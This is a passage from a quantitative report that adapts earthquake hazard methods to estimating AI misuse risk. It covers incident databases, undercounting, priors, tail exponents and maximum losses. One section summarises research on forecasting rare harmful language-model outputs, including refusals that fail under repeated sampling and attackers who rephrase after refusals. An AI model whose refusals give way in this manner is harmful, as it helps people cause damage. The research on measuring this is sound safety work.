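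The entries also vary in size. One AIID entry concerns scammers who used a fake picture of a missing puppy to solicit a vet's fee, and another concerns a platform linked to $75 million in scam proceeds. Without a minimum size, each counts as one incident. The OECD's monitor may also count one event several times, because articles published more than four days apart may be recorded as separate events. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matches for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

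### How much the databases miss

An incident must pass several filters to enter a database. According to Mengesha and colleagues, someone must notice the harm, recognize AI's part in it and record it. The record must then reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. If 80% of the incidents reaching each of these six filters passed it, only 26% of all incidents would end up in the database.

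Some incidents are much more likely to be recorded than others. Dramatic, English-language cases with a vocal victim have the best chance. Terrorism cases have a lower chance because governments may withhold details for national security reasons. The record also depends on the habits of a few people, because 123 named contributors supplied 84% of all submissions to the AIID.

Of the 148 entries that the AIID added between May and July 2026, at least 15 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton, who edits the roundups, had seen reports of faked election videos there and then searched back through the local press. He warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The same caution applies to the increase from the 108 entries he listed for the three months to January 2026. The AIID also adds some incidents years after they happen. One of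 the 148 entries concerns a wrongful arrest in June 2021, so a recent year with few entries may have had more incidents that nobody has researched yet.

Fraud illustrates how large the gap can be. Mengesha and colleagues found 21 AIID entries for 2025 about investment scams that used deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or voices) against people in the United States. The FBI received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud that year, and about 4,400 of them mentioned AI. Older surveys suggest that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to the government or a consumer bureau. If that rate applied to the 4,400 complaints, there would be about 90,000 victims. This estimate is uncertain because many victims can't tell whether a video was fake, and some complaints may mention AI only because the fraudster was selling a bogus AI investment.

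Earthquake catalogues are incomplete too, but seismologists have a standard way to correct for this. Large earthquakes in 1700 were more likely to be recorded than small ones because they did more damage. For each range of magnitudes, seismologists estimate the date after which the catalogue is complete, then divide the number of earthquakes since that date by the number of years. One catalogue might supply 50 usable years for magnitude 4 and 300 for magnitude 7. Without the correction, they would underestimate the rate of small earthquakes. The 1,953-year record behind Cornell's Turkish example probably missed most of the small early ones, which may be one reason for its unusually low b value.

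This correction works because the chance of recording an earthquake depends mainly on its size and date. Misuse follows this pattern less closely, because a large espionage operation can stay secret for years while a fake nude picture at one school makes the local news. But very large losses and mass killings are hard to hide, so a list of them may be nearly complete, though it may not show whether the attackers used AI.

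The evidence about an attack is often split between police and insurers, who see the damage, and AI companies, who see the attacker's conversations with a chatbot. Anthropic identified 793 malicious actors among its users in the year to February 2026, according to figures that Mengesha and colleagues take from a report by the telecoms company Verizon, and the median actor had asked for help with about 15 attack techniques. An analyst would have to match those users to attacks to estimate a rate of harmful incidents. People who run a downloaded model on their own computers would not appear in any company's logs.

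If each incident had the same independent chance q of reaching a database, an analyst who knew q could find the true rate by dividing the recorded rate by q. Epidemiologists sometimes estimate q by comparing two lists. Suppose one list has 50 cases, another has 40, and 20 appear on both. The second list includes 20 of the first list's 50 cases, or 40%. If it also includes about 40% of all cases, the total is about 100.

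The calculation needs lists that miss cases independently. The AIID and the OECD's monitor both depend mainly on the news, so a case that no journalist covers will usually be missing from both. Their overlap would make the record look more complete than it is.

News reports can still help describe known incidents. *News-Informed Probabilistic Models for AI Risk Analysis* (Fumagalli, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2026) uses these reports to build models that estimate, for example, how often a given AI system appears in connection with a given hazard. But such a frequency is a share of reported cases, so using it to estimate ν in the hazard integral also requires a period of observation and an estimate of q.

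### What zero events in T years can show

If a source's true rate is λ, the chance that a complete record of T years contains no events is e^(−λT), the same expression that gave the chance of no exceedance in a window. Here T is known and λ is not, so the expression, called the likelihood, measures how well each possible rate fits the record. It is highest at λ = 0 and falls steadily as λ increases. A record with no events therefore fits all very low rates almost equally well and is evidence only against high ones.

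To get an upper bound, the analyst looks for the rate at which the record would have been a 5% fluke:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/T ≈ 3/T

This is the rule of three. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing nothing would have been below 5%.

| Clean years | 95% upper bound on the rate, per year | Five-year probability at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 78% |
| 30 | 0.1 | 39% |
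| 100 | 0.03 | 14% |
| 300 | 0.01 | 4.9% |

Three years without an event are therefore compatible with a rate of one event a year, and at that rate an event within the next five years is almost certain. In the three-source model, the rate of source C (biological attack) hardly affected the total once it was below 0.01 a year. It would take 300 years without an event to show from the record alone that the rate is that low. Conditions would also have to stay comparable throughout, and AI models have changed a great deal within the last three years.

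If the record includes only a fraction q of events, the upper bound on the rate becomes 3/(qT). If half of all events are missing, the bound after three years with no recorded events is two events a year.

Seismologists can shorten the wait by pooling data from similar faults. Ten such faults watched for 30 years provide 300 fault-years, and if none has produced an earthquake, the bound for each fault is 0.01 a year. A hundred countries watched for three years without an incident provide 300 country-years, but the resulting bound of 0.01 a year applies to one country. The bound for all hundred together is still one a year, so pooling does not tighten the bound on the worldwide rate. It does help a designer who cares about one fault, or a government that cares only about attacks on its own territory and has good reason to think its risk typical.

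Even one event improves the estimate a great deal, because it rules out very low rates as well as very high ones. One event in three years gives a 90% range from about 0.017 to 1.6 a year, which still spans a factor of more than 90. Five events in the same period narrow the range to between 0.66 and 3.5 a year.

How informative an empty record is also depends on the size of loss considered. Source A, criminal extortion, causes a loss above a billion dollars only 0.02 times a year, so three years without one would be unsurprising and reveal almost nothing. However, the same three years would contain about 60 events above 10 million dollars, enough to place the activity rate between 16 and 25 a year. If the size distribution is known, the hazard integral then gives the rate of larger losses. This method fails for a source that has no smaller events to count.

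### What a prior adds

An upper bound does not say how likely an event is. For that, the analyst needs a prior, a distribution that expresses how plausible each rate was before anyone looked at the record. The usual choice is a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to

λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ)

Multiplying this by the likelihood gives another gamma distribution. After n events in T years, a becomes a + n and b becomes b + T. The prior therefore acts like an earlier record of a events in b years. Averaging the chance of a quiet period over all the rates that remain plausible gives the probability of at least one event in the next t years:

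P = 1 − ((b + T)/(b + T + t))^(a + n)

A flat prior treats all rates as equally plausible and corresponds to a = 1 and b = 0. After three years without an event, it makes the chance of one in the next year 1 − 3/4, or 25%. But a prior that is flat for the rate is not flat for the return period, so the result depends on an arbitrary choice between the two. The Jeffreys prior, with a = 1/2 and b = 0, gives the same answer for either, and makes the chance 1 − √(3/4), or 13%. An analyst already confident that the rate is about one in a thousand years might choose a = 1 and b = 997, and would get 0.1%.

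| Prior for source C | Event from C in the next year | Event from C within five years | Event from A, B or C within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 25% | 63% | 67% |
| Jeffreys | 13% | 39% | 47% |
| About one in 1,000 years | 0.1% | 0.5% | 13% |

All three rows use the same three years without an incident. A prior closer to zero could make source C's probability arbitrarily small. With 60 events in three years, the flat and Jeffreys priors give expected rates of 20.3 and 20.2 a year, so the choice between them makes no practical difference.

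The 25% figure comes from a flat prior, which considers a rate between 10 and 11 attacks a year just as plausible as a rate between 0 and 1. Hardly anyone believes that about biological attacks, so the figure isn't neutral, though it is sometimes taken to be. The confident prior also needs to be justified, and because three years of data can't do that, the evidence has to come from events elsewhere.

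### Borrowing a rate

Cornell faced this problem in a hypothetical example with two faults. Past activity on the farther fault, and on others like it, suggested 0.0001 earthquakes above magnitude 4 per year for each kilometre of fault. Nobody had recorded any earthquake on the nearer fault, but he gave it the same rate because the rocks were similar.

By the figures in Cornell's table, the fault with no recorded earthquakes accounts for about 40% of the hazard from strong acceleration at the site, so setting its rate to zero would have removed that share. The fault with recorded earthquakes accounts for under 3%, because it is twice as far away. The lack of recorded earthquakes on the nearer fault was weak evidence for a rate of zero. At the borrowed rate, 100 km of fault produces an earthquake above magnitude 4 only once a century on average, so several decades without one would not be unusual.

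Cornell's physical justification was that similar rocks under similar strain should break about equally often, and geologists can examine both faults. He still listed estimating activity rates among the major difficulties that his method did not remove. For AI misuse, the corresponding argument would be that similar people with similar aims and obstacles attack about equally often. AI may change that rate by changing the obstacles.

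The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and the FBI estimated the damage at more than a billion dollars. If an analyst treats them as the only biological attack that costly in about 50 years, the estimated rate is 0.02 a year, with a 90% range from 0.001 to 0.095. Using this record as a prior with a = 1 and b = 50, and updating it with three years without an incident, gives an 8.6% probability of at least one incident in five years.

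The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, so the borrowed rate mostly reflects how often somebody with training and access decides to attack. An AI model that guided untrained people through the work would add a kind of attacker missing from the old record. If such help made attacks ten times as frequent, the old record would count as one event in 5 years instead of 50, and the five-year probability would rise from 8.6% to 38%. The anthrax case provides no evidence on whether the right multiplier is ten or one.

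Terrorism records may be more useful for helping estimate one part of the rate, the number of groups that want to kill large numbers of people, than for estimating the whole rate. AI may change that number less than it changes the groups' ability to kill. The analyst could take the number from the records and estimate separately how often such groups attempt a biological attack and how often they succeed. But these parts are not independent, because groups that would have used bombs may switch to biological attacks if those become easier.

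Cybercrime has much richer records. Verizon's report for the year to October 2025 covers more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches. Attacks that used AI are a subset of all attacks, so the overall rate is an upper bound on the rate of attacks that used AI, at least for the kinds of organization the data cover. Extortion had the same motive and victims before language models existed, so borrowing its overall rate is easy to defend. It is harder to work out how much of that rate involves AI.

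### Whether AI misuse has a reference class

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make a broader objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An estimate from past events needs a reference class, a set of events similar enough to the one in question. Car insurers have one, and using a different set of drivers might change their estimates by 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no reference class exists for human extinction caused by AI, because animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are not evidence about whether people will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. In their view, asking forecasters for a number does not help, because forecasters need the same evidence and simply don't have to explain how they used it. They add that a government imposing burdensome restrictions owes the public a justification, and that a number without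 an explanation is not enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor write about extinction, and they describe its uniqueness as "a matter of degree, not kind". Most misuse is much closer to car accidents. For example, criminals extorted money from companies before language models existed, and they still seek it from the same sort of victim. Biological attacks are harder to classify, and belong somewhere near the unusual political events for which the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock defends reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor quote his example of Greece leaving the euro. No country had done that, but it could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

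An analyst can likewise calculate source C's rate from several classes of events, such as sabotage by laboratory insiders or terrorist attacks with any unconventional weapon. If every class gives a rate below 0.01 a year, the choice between them hardly matters. If the rates run from 0.001 to 0.1, the objection holds for source C, and the analyst should report the range rather than choose one rate. Publishing the classes also partly provides the justification that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for, since critics can then dispute the choice. It would not, and should not, satisfy them for estimates of extinction risk.

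Narayanan and Kapoor do accept one estimate for a catastrophe that nobody has observed. Astronomers can extrapolate the frequency of enormous asteroid impacts from thousands of known small ones. Narayanan and Kapoor think this works only because asteroids are a purely physical system. For Source A, analysts can similarly extrapolate from many moderate extortion events to a few huge ones, with the added risk that criminals change their methods. They cannot do this for Source C, because there is no long series of small AI-assisted biological attacks.

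### Three kinds of non-estimable rate

A rate is non-estimable when the evidence cannot narrow it enough for the decision at hand. Mengesha and colleagues instead use a fixed rule and decline to give an estimate when experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. This is sensible for a general monitoring system, but a fixed rule can be too strict or too lax for a particular decision. For source C, a range from 0.00001 to 0.01 a year spans a factor of 1,000 but hardly changes the five-year total, while the tenfold range from 0.01 to 0.1 changes it a great deal.

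Rates can be non-estimable for different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

Biological attack is the clearest case of too little data. Such attacks are easy to define, and investigators would look hard for AI's part in one, but almost none have occurred. More years of observation would help, but slowly, as the rule of three shows. Near misses and a well-chosen comparison can help sooner.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to find out whether AI-enabled attacks were causing more data breaches at large financial firms. No source recorded how far AI was involved in each breach, so they assumed that nearly all sophisticated attacks now use it. Verizon's figures showed breaches at those firms falling from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The researchers attributed the fall mainly to noise and to changes in which organizations supplied data,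 and they classified the trend as unknown.

Ten more years of such data would make the estimate of the total rate more precise but wouldn't show what the rate would have been without AI. Estimating that requires different data, such as records of what attackers asked AI models to do, or a comparison between attackers with and without access. The total rate is enough for an analyst who only wants the probability of a billion-dollar cyber attack, but a government deciding whether to restrict an AI model needs to know the uplift, because restrictions would at most remove that.

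When **nobody has defined a source**, the analyst has no events to count and cannot count years without incidents either, since an absence of entries means little if nobody was looking. More data cannot help until somebody describes the source. Sidhu and colleagues warn of a related problem in classification, that a scheme based on the technology of ten years ago would now put most incidents under "other".

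An analyst can define a catch-all source by its outcome, for example any AI misuse incident that costs more than a billion dollars, whatever the method. The rule of three then applies to all sources together, including those nobody has imagined. Three years without such an incident would put the combined rate below one a year, provided investigators would have discovered AI's role in one.

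## The sizes of misuse harms and the unknown upper limit

Analysts can calculate the rate of billion-dollar extortion losses from a count of moderate ones only if they know the size distribution, as the fourth premise assumes. In practice, they have to infer the distribution from small and moderate events and assume that the largest events follow the same pattern.

### Why small earthquakes reveal the rate of large ones

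Under the Gutenberg–Richter law with b equal to 1, a region with 100 earthquakes a year above magnitude 4 should have one a year above magnitude 6 and one a decade above magnitude 7. A seismologist can therefore count small earthquakes for a few years and estimate the rate of large ones, if a single law holds across the whole range of sizes.

Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, on which each unit means about 32 times as much energy. Stated in terms of energy, the same law is a power law. Dollars and deaths have no magnitude scale, but their sizes can follow a power law too:

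P(H > h) = (h₀/h)^α

H is the harm from one event, h₀ is the minimum size and α is the tail exponent. If α is 1, events ten times as large are ten times as rare. If α is 0.7, they are five times as rare, and if α is 1.3, they are twenty times as rare. Rock mechanics gives seismologists some reason to expect the same law to hold across many sizes. For human-caused harm, the case for a power law is based almost entirely on how well power laws have fitted past data.

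### Twenty incidents and a billion dollars

If losses from source A, criminal extortion, follow a power law, the figures used so far correspond to a tail exponent of 1.5. The arithmetic is simpler if the minimum loss is 1 million dollars instead of 10 million. With 20 events a year above 1 million dollars, an exponent of 1.0 gives the same rate of billion-dollar losses as before, 0.02 a year.

| Tail exponent | Share of events above $1 billion | Events above $1 billion, per year | Five-year probability |
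|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 in 126 | 0.16 | 55% |
| 1.0 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | 9.5% |
| 1.3 | 1 in 7,900 | 0.0025 | 1.3% |

The standard estimate of the exponent from n losses h₁ to hₙ is

α = n / Σ ln(hᵢ/h₀)

and its standard error is about α/√n. For 20 losses and an exponent near 1, the standard error is 0.22, so one year of data cannot tell the three rows of the table apart. If the estimate comes out at exactly 1.0, the 95% range runs from about 0.61 to 1.48. The five-year probability could then be anywhere from 0.4% to 77%.

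The same 20 events are enough to estimate the activity rate to within about a fifth, so most of the uncertainty comes from the exponent. To estimate the rate of billion-dollar losses to within a factor of two, an analyst would need about 380 events, or 19 years of records during which extortion did not change.

Lowering the minimum size adds events and reduces the standard error, but it may bring in petty frauds that follow a different pattern. Raising it to 10 million dollars shortens the extrapolation but, with an exponent of 1.0, would leave only two events a year to fit.

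Incident databases also introduce bias because they record large events more reliably than small ones. Suppose a database is ten times as likely to record a billion-dollar loss as a million-dollar loss, and the chance rises steadily in between. A true exponent of 1.0 would then look like 0.67. An analyst who corrected the count for missing incidents but kept the exponent of 0.67 would overstate the rate of billion-dollar losses several times.

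### Terrorism, data breaches and car accidents

Terrorism has a much longer record than AI misuse. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) analysed 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007 to see how surprising the attacks of 11 September 2001 were, given all the others. By the count they used, the September 11 attacks killed 2,749 people in New York, while the next largest event in the data killed about 500.

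They removed the 2001 event, resampled the remaining attacks 10,000 times and fitted a curve each time to those that killed at least ten people. When they fitted a power law, the tail exponent was 1.4. (They report 2.4, the exponent of the probability density, which is always one higher.) They also fitted the stretched exponential and the log-normal, which eventually fall faster than any power law.

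| Curve fitted to the tail | At least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% range | Forecast for 2012–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 30% | 20–41% | 46% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% | 31% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% | 19% |

The forecasts assume 2,000 deadly attacks a year, about the level of 2007. When Clauset and Woodard also estimated the minimum size for the power law from the data, the historical probability rose to 35%, with a range from 18% to 67%.

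None of these results makes the 2001 attacks an outlier, which is good evidence that small attacks carry information about large ones. But even with around a thousand attacks that killed ten or more people, the data could not rule out any of the three curves, and the choice of curve changed the estimate almost threefold. An analyst with 20 extortion cases could not determine which curve to use.

The estimated probability also depended on how Clauset and Woodard grouped the attacks. When they fitted each type of weapon separately and combined the results, the historical probability was 56% instead of 30%, although the ranges overlap. International attacks made up 12% of the data but had a heavy tail, with an exponent of only 0.93, and on their own gave a probability of 48%. Chemical and biological attacks also had a heavy tail, but were so rare at every size that they contributed little. Cornell's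 method requires the analyst to divide events into sources, and for human-caused harm that division can change the estimated tail.

*Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), one of the published replies, objected to predicting rare events from previous history alone. In their *Rejoinder*, Clauset and Woodard (2014) admitted that the regularity was a puzzle, since individual attacks depend so much on circumstance. They suggested that terrorism as a whole may be less unpredictable than people assume. Their suggestion concerns worldwide totals over decades, whereas a single new kind of AI misuse has too few incidents and too short a history for its peculiarities to average out.

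Studies of data breaches also disagree about which curve fits. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2010) found that the number of personal records lost per breach followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.7. *Hype and Heavy Tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) found that breach sizes followed a log-normal curve. Both measured records, and converting records into dollars can change the exponent. If the cost of a breach grew in proportion to the number of records, the exponent for cost would also be 0.7, but if a breach with ten times as many records cost only five times as much, it would be about 1.0. These two exponents are the first two rows of the extortion table, with five-year probabilities of 55% and 9.5%.

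Severity data for AI incidents hardly exist. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents from the AI Incident Database. The database's severity ratings were "negligible" for 33 of them, "minor" for 39, "substantial" for three and "severe" for none, so 96% were negligible or minor.

These incidents are mostly accidents, not misuse. Their ratings measure impact on national security rather than physical harm, and neither the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 nor the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian is rated severe. One of the three cases rated substantial was a set of allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its software. Even if the ratings did measure harm, four labels would not be enough to estimate a tail exponent, because nobody knows how many times worse "severe" is than "substantial".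 By the rule of three, finding no severe cases among 75 is also compatible with a true share of up to 4%.

### Whether there is a largest possible event

A power law has no upper limit, but seismologists cut it off at a maximum magnitude because faults are finite. For misuse, the cut-off would be the largest loss that one event could cause.

The upper limit on losses affects expected harm far more than it affects the rate of exceeding a given loss, unless the limit is close to that loss. With a tail exponent of 1.0, source A causes a loss above a billion dollars 0.0200 times a year if losses have no limit, and 0.0198 times if the limit is 100 billion. A limit of 2 billion would halve the rate. With an exponent of 0.7, the average loss per event is 16 million dollars if the limit is a billion and 145 million if it is a trillion. With no limit, the average is infinite for any exponent of 1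 or below.

*Estimation of the maximum magnitude* (Holschneider, Zöller and Hainzl, 2011) argues that an earthquake catalogue alone is not enough to determine the maximum possible magnitude. *Can we test for the maximum possible earthquake magnitude?* (Holschneider, Zöller and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the difficulty with Japan, which has some of the best earthquake records in the world. Its catalogue lists 180 earthquakes between 684 and 2012, with magnitudes from 7 up to 9.0, the size of the 2011 Tohoku earthquake.

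Suppose, absurdly, that Japanese earthquakes had no maximum. With the region's b value of 0.92, each earthquake above magnitude 7 would have a 1.4% chance of exceeding magnitude 9. The chance that none of the 180 did so would be

(1 − 0.0145)^180 ≈ 0.07

More than thirteen centuries of records therefore cannot exclude an infinite maximum at the usual 95% confidence. At 90% confidence, Holschneider and colleagues' formula gives an upper limit of about magnitude 10.0. They prove that no other test based on the same catalogue and law can do better.

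A prior does not fix the estimate of the maximum. Once the assumed maximum is well above the largest recorded earthquake, raising it further hardly changes how well the model fits the data. If the analyst starts by treating all maximum values as equally plausible, the data cannot rule out arbitrarily high ones, and the resulting probabilities do not add up to one. Assuming that the maximum lies below some ceiling makes them add up to one, but Holschneider and colleagues point out that the answer then depends heavily on the chosen ceiling.

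More data eventually help, but only the very largest events add much information, as Zöller and Holschneider (2016) emphasize in *The earthquake history in a fault zone tells us almost nothing*. *Time window to constrain the corner value of the global seismic-moment distribution* (2019) found that worldwide records up to the end of 2017 had just begun to confine the cut-off to between magnitude 9.1 and 10.8, a difference of a factor of about 350 in energy. One earthquake of magnitude 9.5 or more by 2047 would remove the upper bound again.

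Some earthquake catalogues do give tight limits. For the Groningen gas field in the Netherlands, *Estimating the maximum possible earthquake magnitude using extreme value methodology* (2017) calculated 90% upper limits between about magnitude 4.0 and 4.5, depending on the method. Japan also has a finite limit at 90% confidence, so the two cases don't quite contradict each other. But they show that how hard it is to set a limit depends on the region and on how sure the analyst needs to be.

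Suppose that extortion losses from source A cannot exceed a billion dollars, and that the analyst knows the exponent is 1.0 but not the limit. To reject unlimited losses at 95% confidence, the analyst would need a record of about 3,000 incidents, none above a billion dollars. At 20 incidents a year, collecting that record would take about 150 years.

### What could bound an AI-enabled harm

Holschneider and colleagues think the most promising solution is information independent of the earthquake catalogue, such as the longest stretch of fault that could break at once, which geologists can estimate by measuring the fault. The nearest equivalent for a cyber attack is the number of organizations that share a vulnerable product, multiplied by the most that each could lose before it restored its systems. If 50,000 firms use the product and none could lose more than $2 million, the direct damage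 cannot exceed $100 billion.

That bound is real but has little effect at a billion-dollar threshold, as the 0.0198 above shows. It would be decisive only for a product used by a few hundred small firms. It also leaves out customers and suppliers who lose money when the firms stop working, and it assumes that the attacker exploits only one product. The length of a fault is fixed, but an attacker can look for a second vulnerability, and an AI system that speeds up the search would raise the limit without any change to the product.

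In extortion, victims' ability to pay limits the ransom but not the damage. Deaths from a biological attack cannot exceed the number of people alive, but that limit is far above any threshold a government would choose. Tighter limits would have to come from biology and from how fast health authorities respond. The involvement of AI does not create a separate limit in any of these cases.

Seismologists choosing a maximum magnitude usually give several values. *Maximum magnitude (Mmax) in the central and eastern United States* (Wheeler, 2016) reports that the 2014 national model used four weighted values for each of two types of crust in that region, with averages of 7.0 and 7.4. An analyst of misuse could do the same with limits of $2 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion, which would at least show readers where the result depends on the choice of limit.

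Holschneider and colleagues prefer to estimate the largest event expected within a fixed window rather than the maximum for all time. This quantity is finite even if losses have no limit. For source A, the loss with a 5% chance of being exceeded in five years is 340 million dollars if the tail exponent is 1.3, 1.9 billion if it is 1.0 and 50 billion if it is 0.7. The estimate therefore still depends heavily on the exponent, which 20 incidents were too few to determine.

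### When the largest events have a different cause

All of these calculations assume that large events are scaled-up versions of small ones. In seismology, the main challenge to that assumption is the characteristic-earthquake model, in which a large fault tends to break along its whole length in earthquakes of similar size, and these are more common than one would predict from the fault's small earthquakes.

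*Fault behavior and characteristic earthquakes* (Schwartz and Coppersmith, 1984) compared recorded earthquakes with geological traces of older ones on the Wasatch fault in Utah and the San Andreas fault in California. Extrapolating from the rate of small earthquakes led to "gross underestimates" of the rate of large ones. *The Gutenberg-Richter or Characteristic Earthquake Distribution, Which is it?* (Wesnousky, 1994) found the same pattern on four faults in southern California, but a fifth, the San Jacinto, followed the Gutenberg–Richter law.

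Later work has often disagreed. *Characteristic earthquake model, 1884 -- 2011, R.I.P* (2012) rejects the model and presents data without the surplus of magnitude 6 earthquakes that it predicts. *Southern San Andreas Fault seismicity is consistent with the Gutenberg-Richter magnitude-frequency distribution* (2015) draws the conclusion in its title about one of the faults that had inspired the model. Yet the idea remains common in hazard analysis, and Page, Milner and Field note in *Testing Characteristic Magnitude Distributions in Modern PSHA Models* that it can also emerge from how modern models combine short earthquake records with long-term geological data.

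*Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009) calls events too large to fit the pattern of the rest "dragon-kings", and suggests that characteristic earthquakes may be an example. It explains that this is hard to test. Researchers who draw a narrow strip around one large fault report an excess of large earthquakes, but nobody can say unambiguously how wide the strip should be, and so which earthquakes belong to the fault. *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* (2024) describes catalogues with the opposite departure, in which large earthquakes are rarer than the small ones imply.

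An analyst of misuse draws similar boundaries around sources, but with less evidence. An extortion agent that spread from one company to a thousand others without being told to would work by a different mechanism from ordinary extortion, and the many ordinary cases are poor evidence of how often such a spread would happen.

Suppose that such runaway attacks cause more than a billion dollars in losses once in 200 years, or 0.005 times a year. They raise the five-year probability of a loss that large from 9.5% to 12% if ordinary extortion has an exponent of 1.0, and from 1.3% to 3.7%, nearly tripling it, if the exponent is 1.3. Over those 200 years, they would add only one event to a record of about 4,000. No statistical test on the smaller events could reveal them, so the model needs a separate source for them, with a rate estimated from other evidence.

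Clauset and Woodard take the opposite view of terrorism. They conclude that the largest attacks may not arise from fundamentally different processes than the small ones, because the 2001 attacks fit the general pattern of attack sizes. This is a fair reading, but one event can't rule out a separate mechanism that happens to produce attacks of about that size.

### Forecasting rare outputs of AI models

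AI developers have data that seismologists lack, because they can ask a model the same thing thousands of times and count how often it gives a harmful answer. Two recent papers use extreme-value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers that are too rare to appear in such tests.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from the elicitation probability, the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour. This probability is tiny for most queries, so most of the danger comes from the few riskiest ones. They find that the negative logarithm of the highest elicitation probability tends to fall as a power of the number of queries.

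For example, suppose that the riskiest query among 100 succeeds once in a million tries, and the riskiest among 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000. The negative natural logarithm of the probability falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, it reaches 4.1 at 100,000 queries, where the riskiest query would succeed about 1.7% of the time, though a developer who tested only 1,000 queries might have thought the model safe.

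Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest values in a test set. They tried the method on machine-written requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The choice of curve mattered even though the researchers could generate as many queries as they wanted. In tests of the riskiest query, the method's forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a log-normal fit to all the data.

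Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measure the individual probabilities as well as ordinary repeated sampling does, with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how likely the unaltered model would have been to give it.

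A model that rarely gives harmful answers can still give one to most harmful requests if each is repeated enough times. The small open model Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests harmfully when it had one attempt at each. After 10,000 attempts at each, it had answered 74% harmfully at least once. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent-looking changes in wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, although estimates from a set of queries could still predict the risk on new ones.

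A developer could use these forecasts in the hazard integral as the chance that a model's refusal fails, but they cannot replace the integral. Suppose users send a model a million queries a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer. The model then gives about 365 harmful answers a year. If one in 100,000 of those answers led to a billion-dollar loss, the exceedance rate for that loss would be about 0.004 a year. If one in 10 million did, it would be about 0.00004. Testing can narrow the estimate of 365, but the chance that a harmful answer leads to such a loss depends on who asked, whether they could have found the answer elsewhere, and whether they could carry out an attack.

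The forecasts also assume that real use resembles the test. Jones and colleagues model adversaries who do not adapt, and draw their test queries and simulated deployment from the same distribution. A determined attacker rephrases a request after each refusal, and the wording results suggest that this could matter a great deal. The same attacker might also send thousands of related queries, so it is misleading to treat each one as a separate chance of an attack.

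The forecasts also don't measure the size of the harm. They count answers that meet a definition of harmful, often by checking whether a particular word or sentence appears. They would count an answer that helps a thief steal a thousand dollars the same as one that helps a gang shut down a port.

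## Rates that change within the window

In the calculations so far, source A (criminal extortion) has caused billion-dollar losses at a constant rate of 0.02 a year throughout the window. The fifth premise requires the analyst to know the rate across the whole window and events to be independent of one another. Seismologists can usually assume a constant rate because the strain on a fault builds up over centuries. But AI models and the defences against people who misuse them change within months.

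### Cornell's formula for a changing rate

Cornell counted the constant rate among his more fundamental assumptions, but he needed only "a minor modification" to drop it. He replaced the rate multiplied by the length of the window with the integral of the rate over the window:

P = 1 − exp(−p ∫₀ᵗ ν(τ) dτ)

Here ν(τ) is the activity rate at time τ, t is the length of the window, and p is the probability that an event passes the threshold. The integral is the expected number of events in the window. The rate affects P only through this total, so a rate that rises and then falls gives the same probability as a constant rate with the same average.

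If an exceedance rate starts at λ₀ and doubles every d years, the expected number of exceedances is

Λ = λ₀ × (d / ln 2) × (2^(t/d) − 1)

For source A, λ₀ is 0.02 and t is five years.

| Change in source A's rate | Expected losses above $1 billion | Five-year probability |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every year | 0.028 | 2.8% |
| Halves every two years | 0.048 | 4.6% |
| Stays constant | 0.10 | 9.5% |
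| Doubles every five years | 0.14 | 13% |
| Doubles every two years | 0.27 | 24% |
| Doubles every year | 0.89 | 59% |

If the rate doubles in a single jump each year instead of growing smoothly, the exceedance probability is 46% instead of 59%. With smooth yearly doubling, just over half of the expected losses fall in the fifth year, which the analyst knows least about.

Cornell's formula keeps p fixed, but p can also change over time, and then it belongs inside the integral. Source A's figures correspond to a tail exponent of 1.5 above 10 million dollars. If AI helped gangs attack larger victims and the exponent fell to 1.3, the share of these events above a billion dollars would rise from one in 1,000 to about one in 400. The exceedance rate would then be two and a half times as high, even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

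Source A's record of about 60 costly events in three years gives a fairly good estimate of its activity rate but a much less precise estimate of growth. For n events spread fairly evenly over T years, the standard error of the yearly growth rate is about √(12/n)/T, or 0.15 here. Even if exactly 20 events had occurred in each year, the 95% range would run from a decline of 25% a year to growth of 34%. Starting from a rate of 0.02 a year today, those two trends would give five-year probabilities of 5% and 20% if they continued. Sources B and C have too few events to show any trend.

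### Growth in capability and growth in reports

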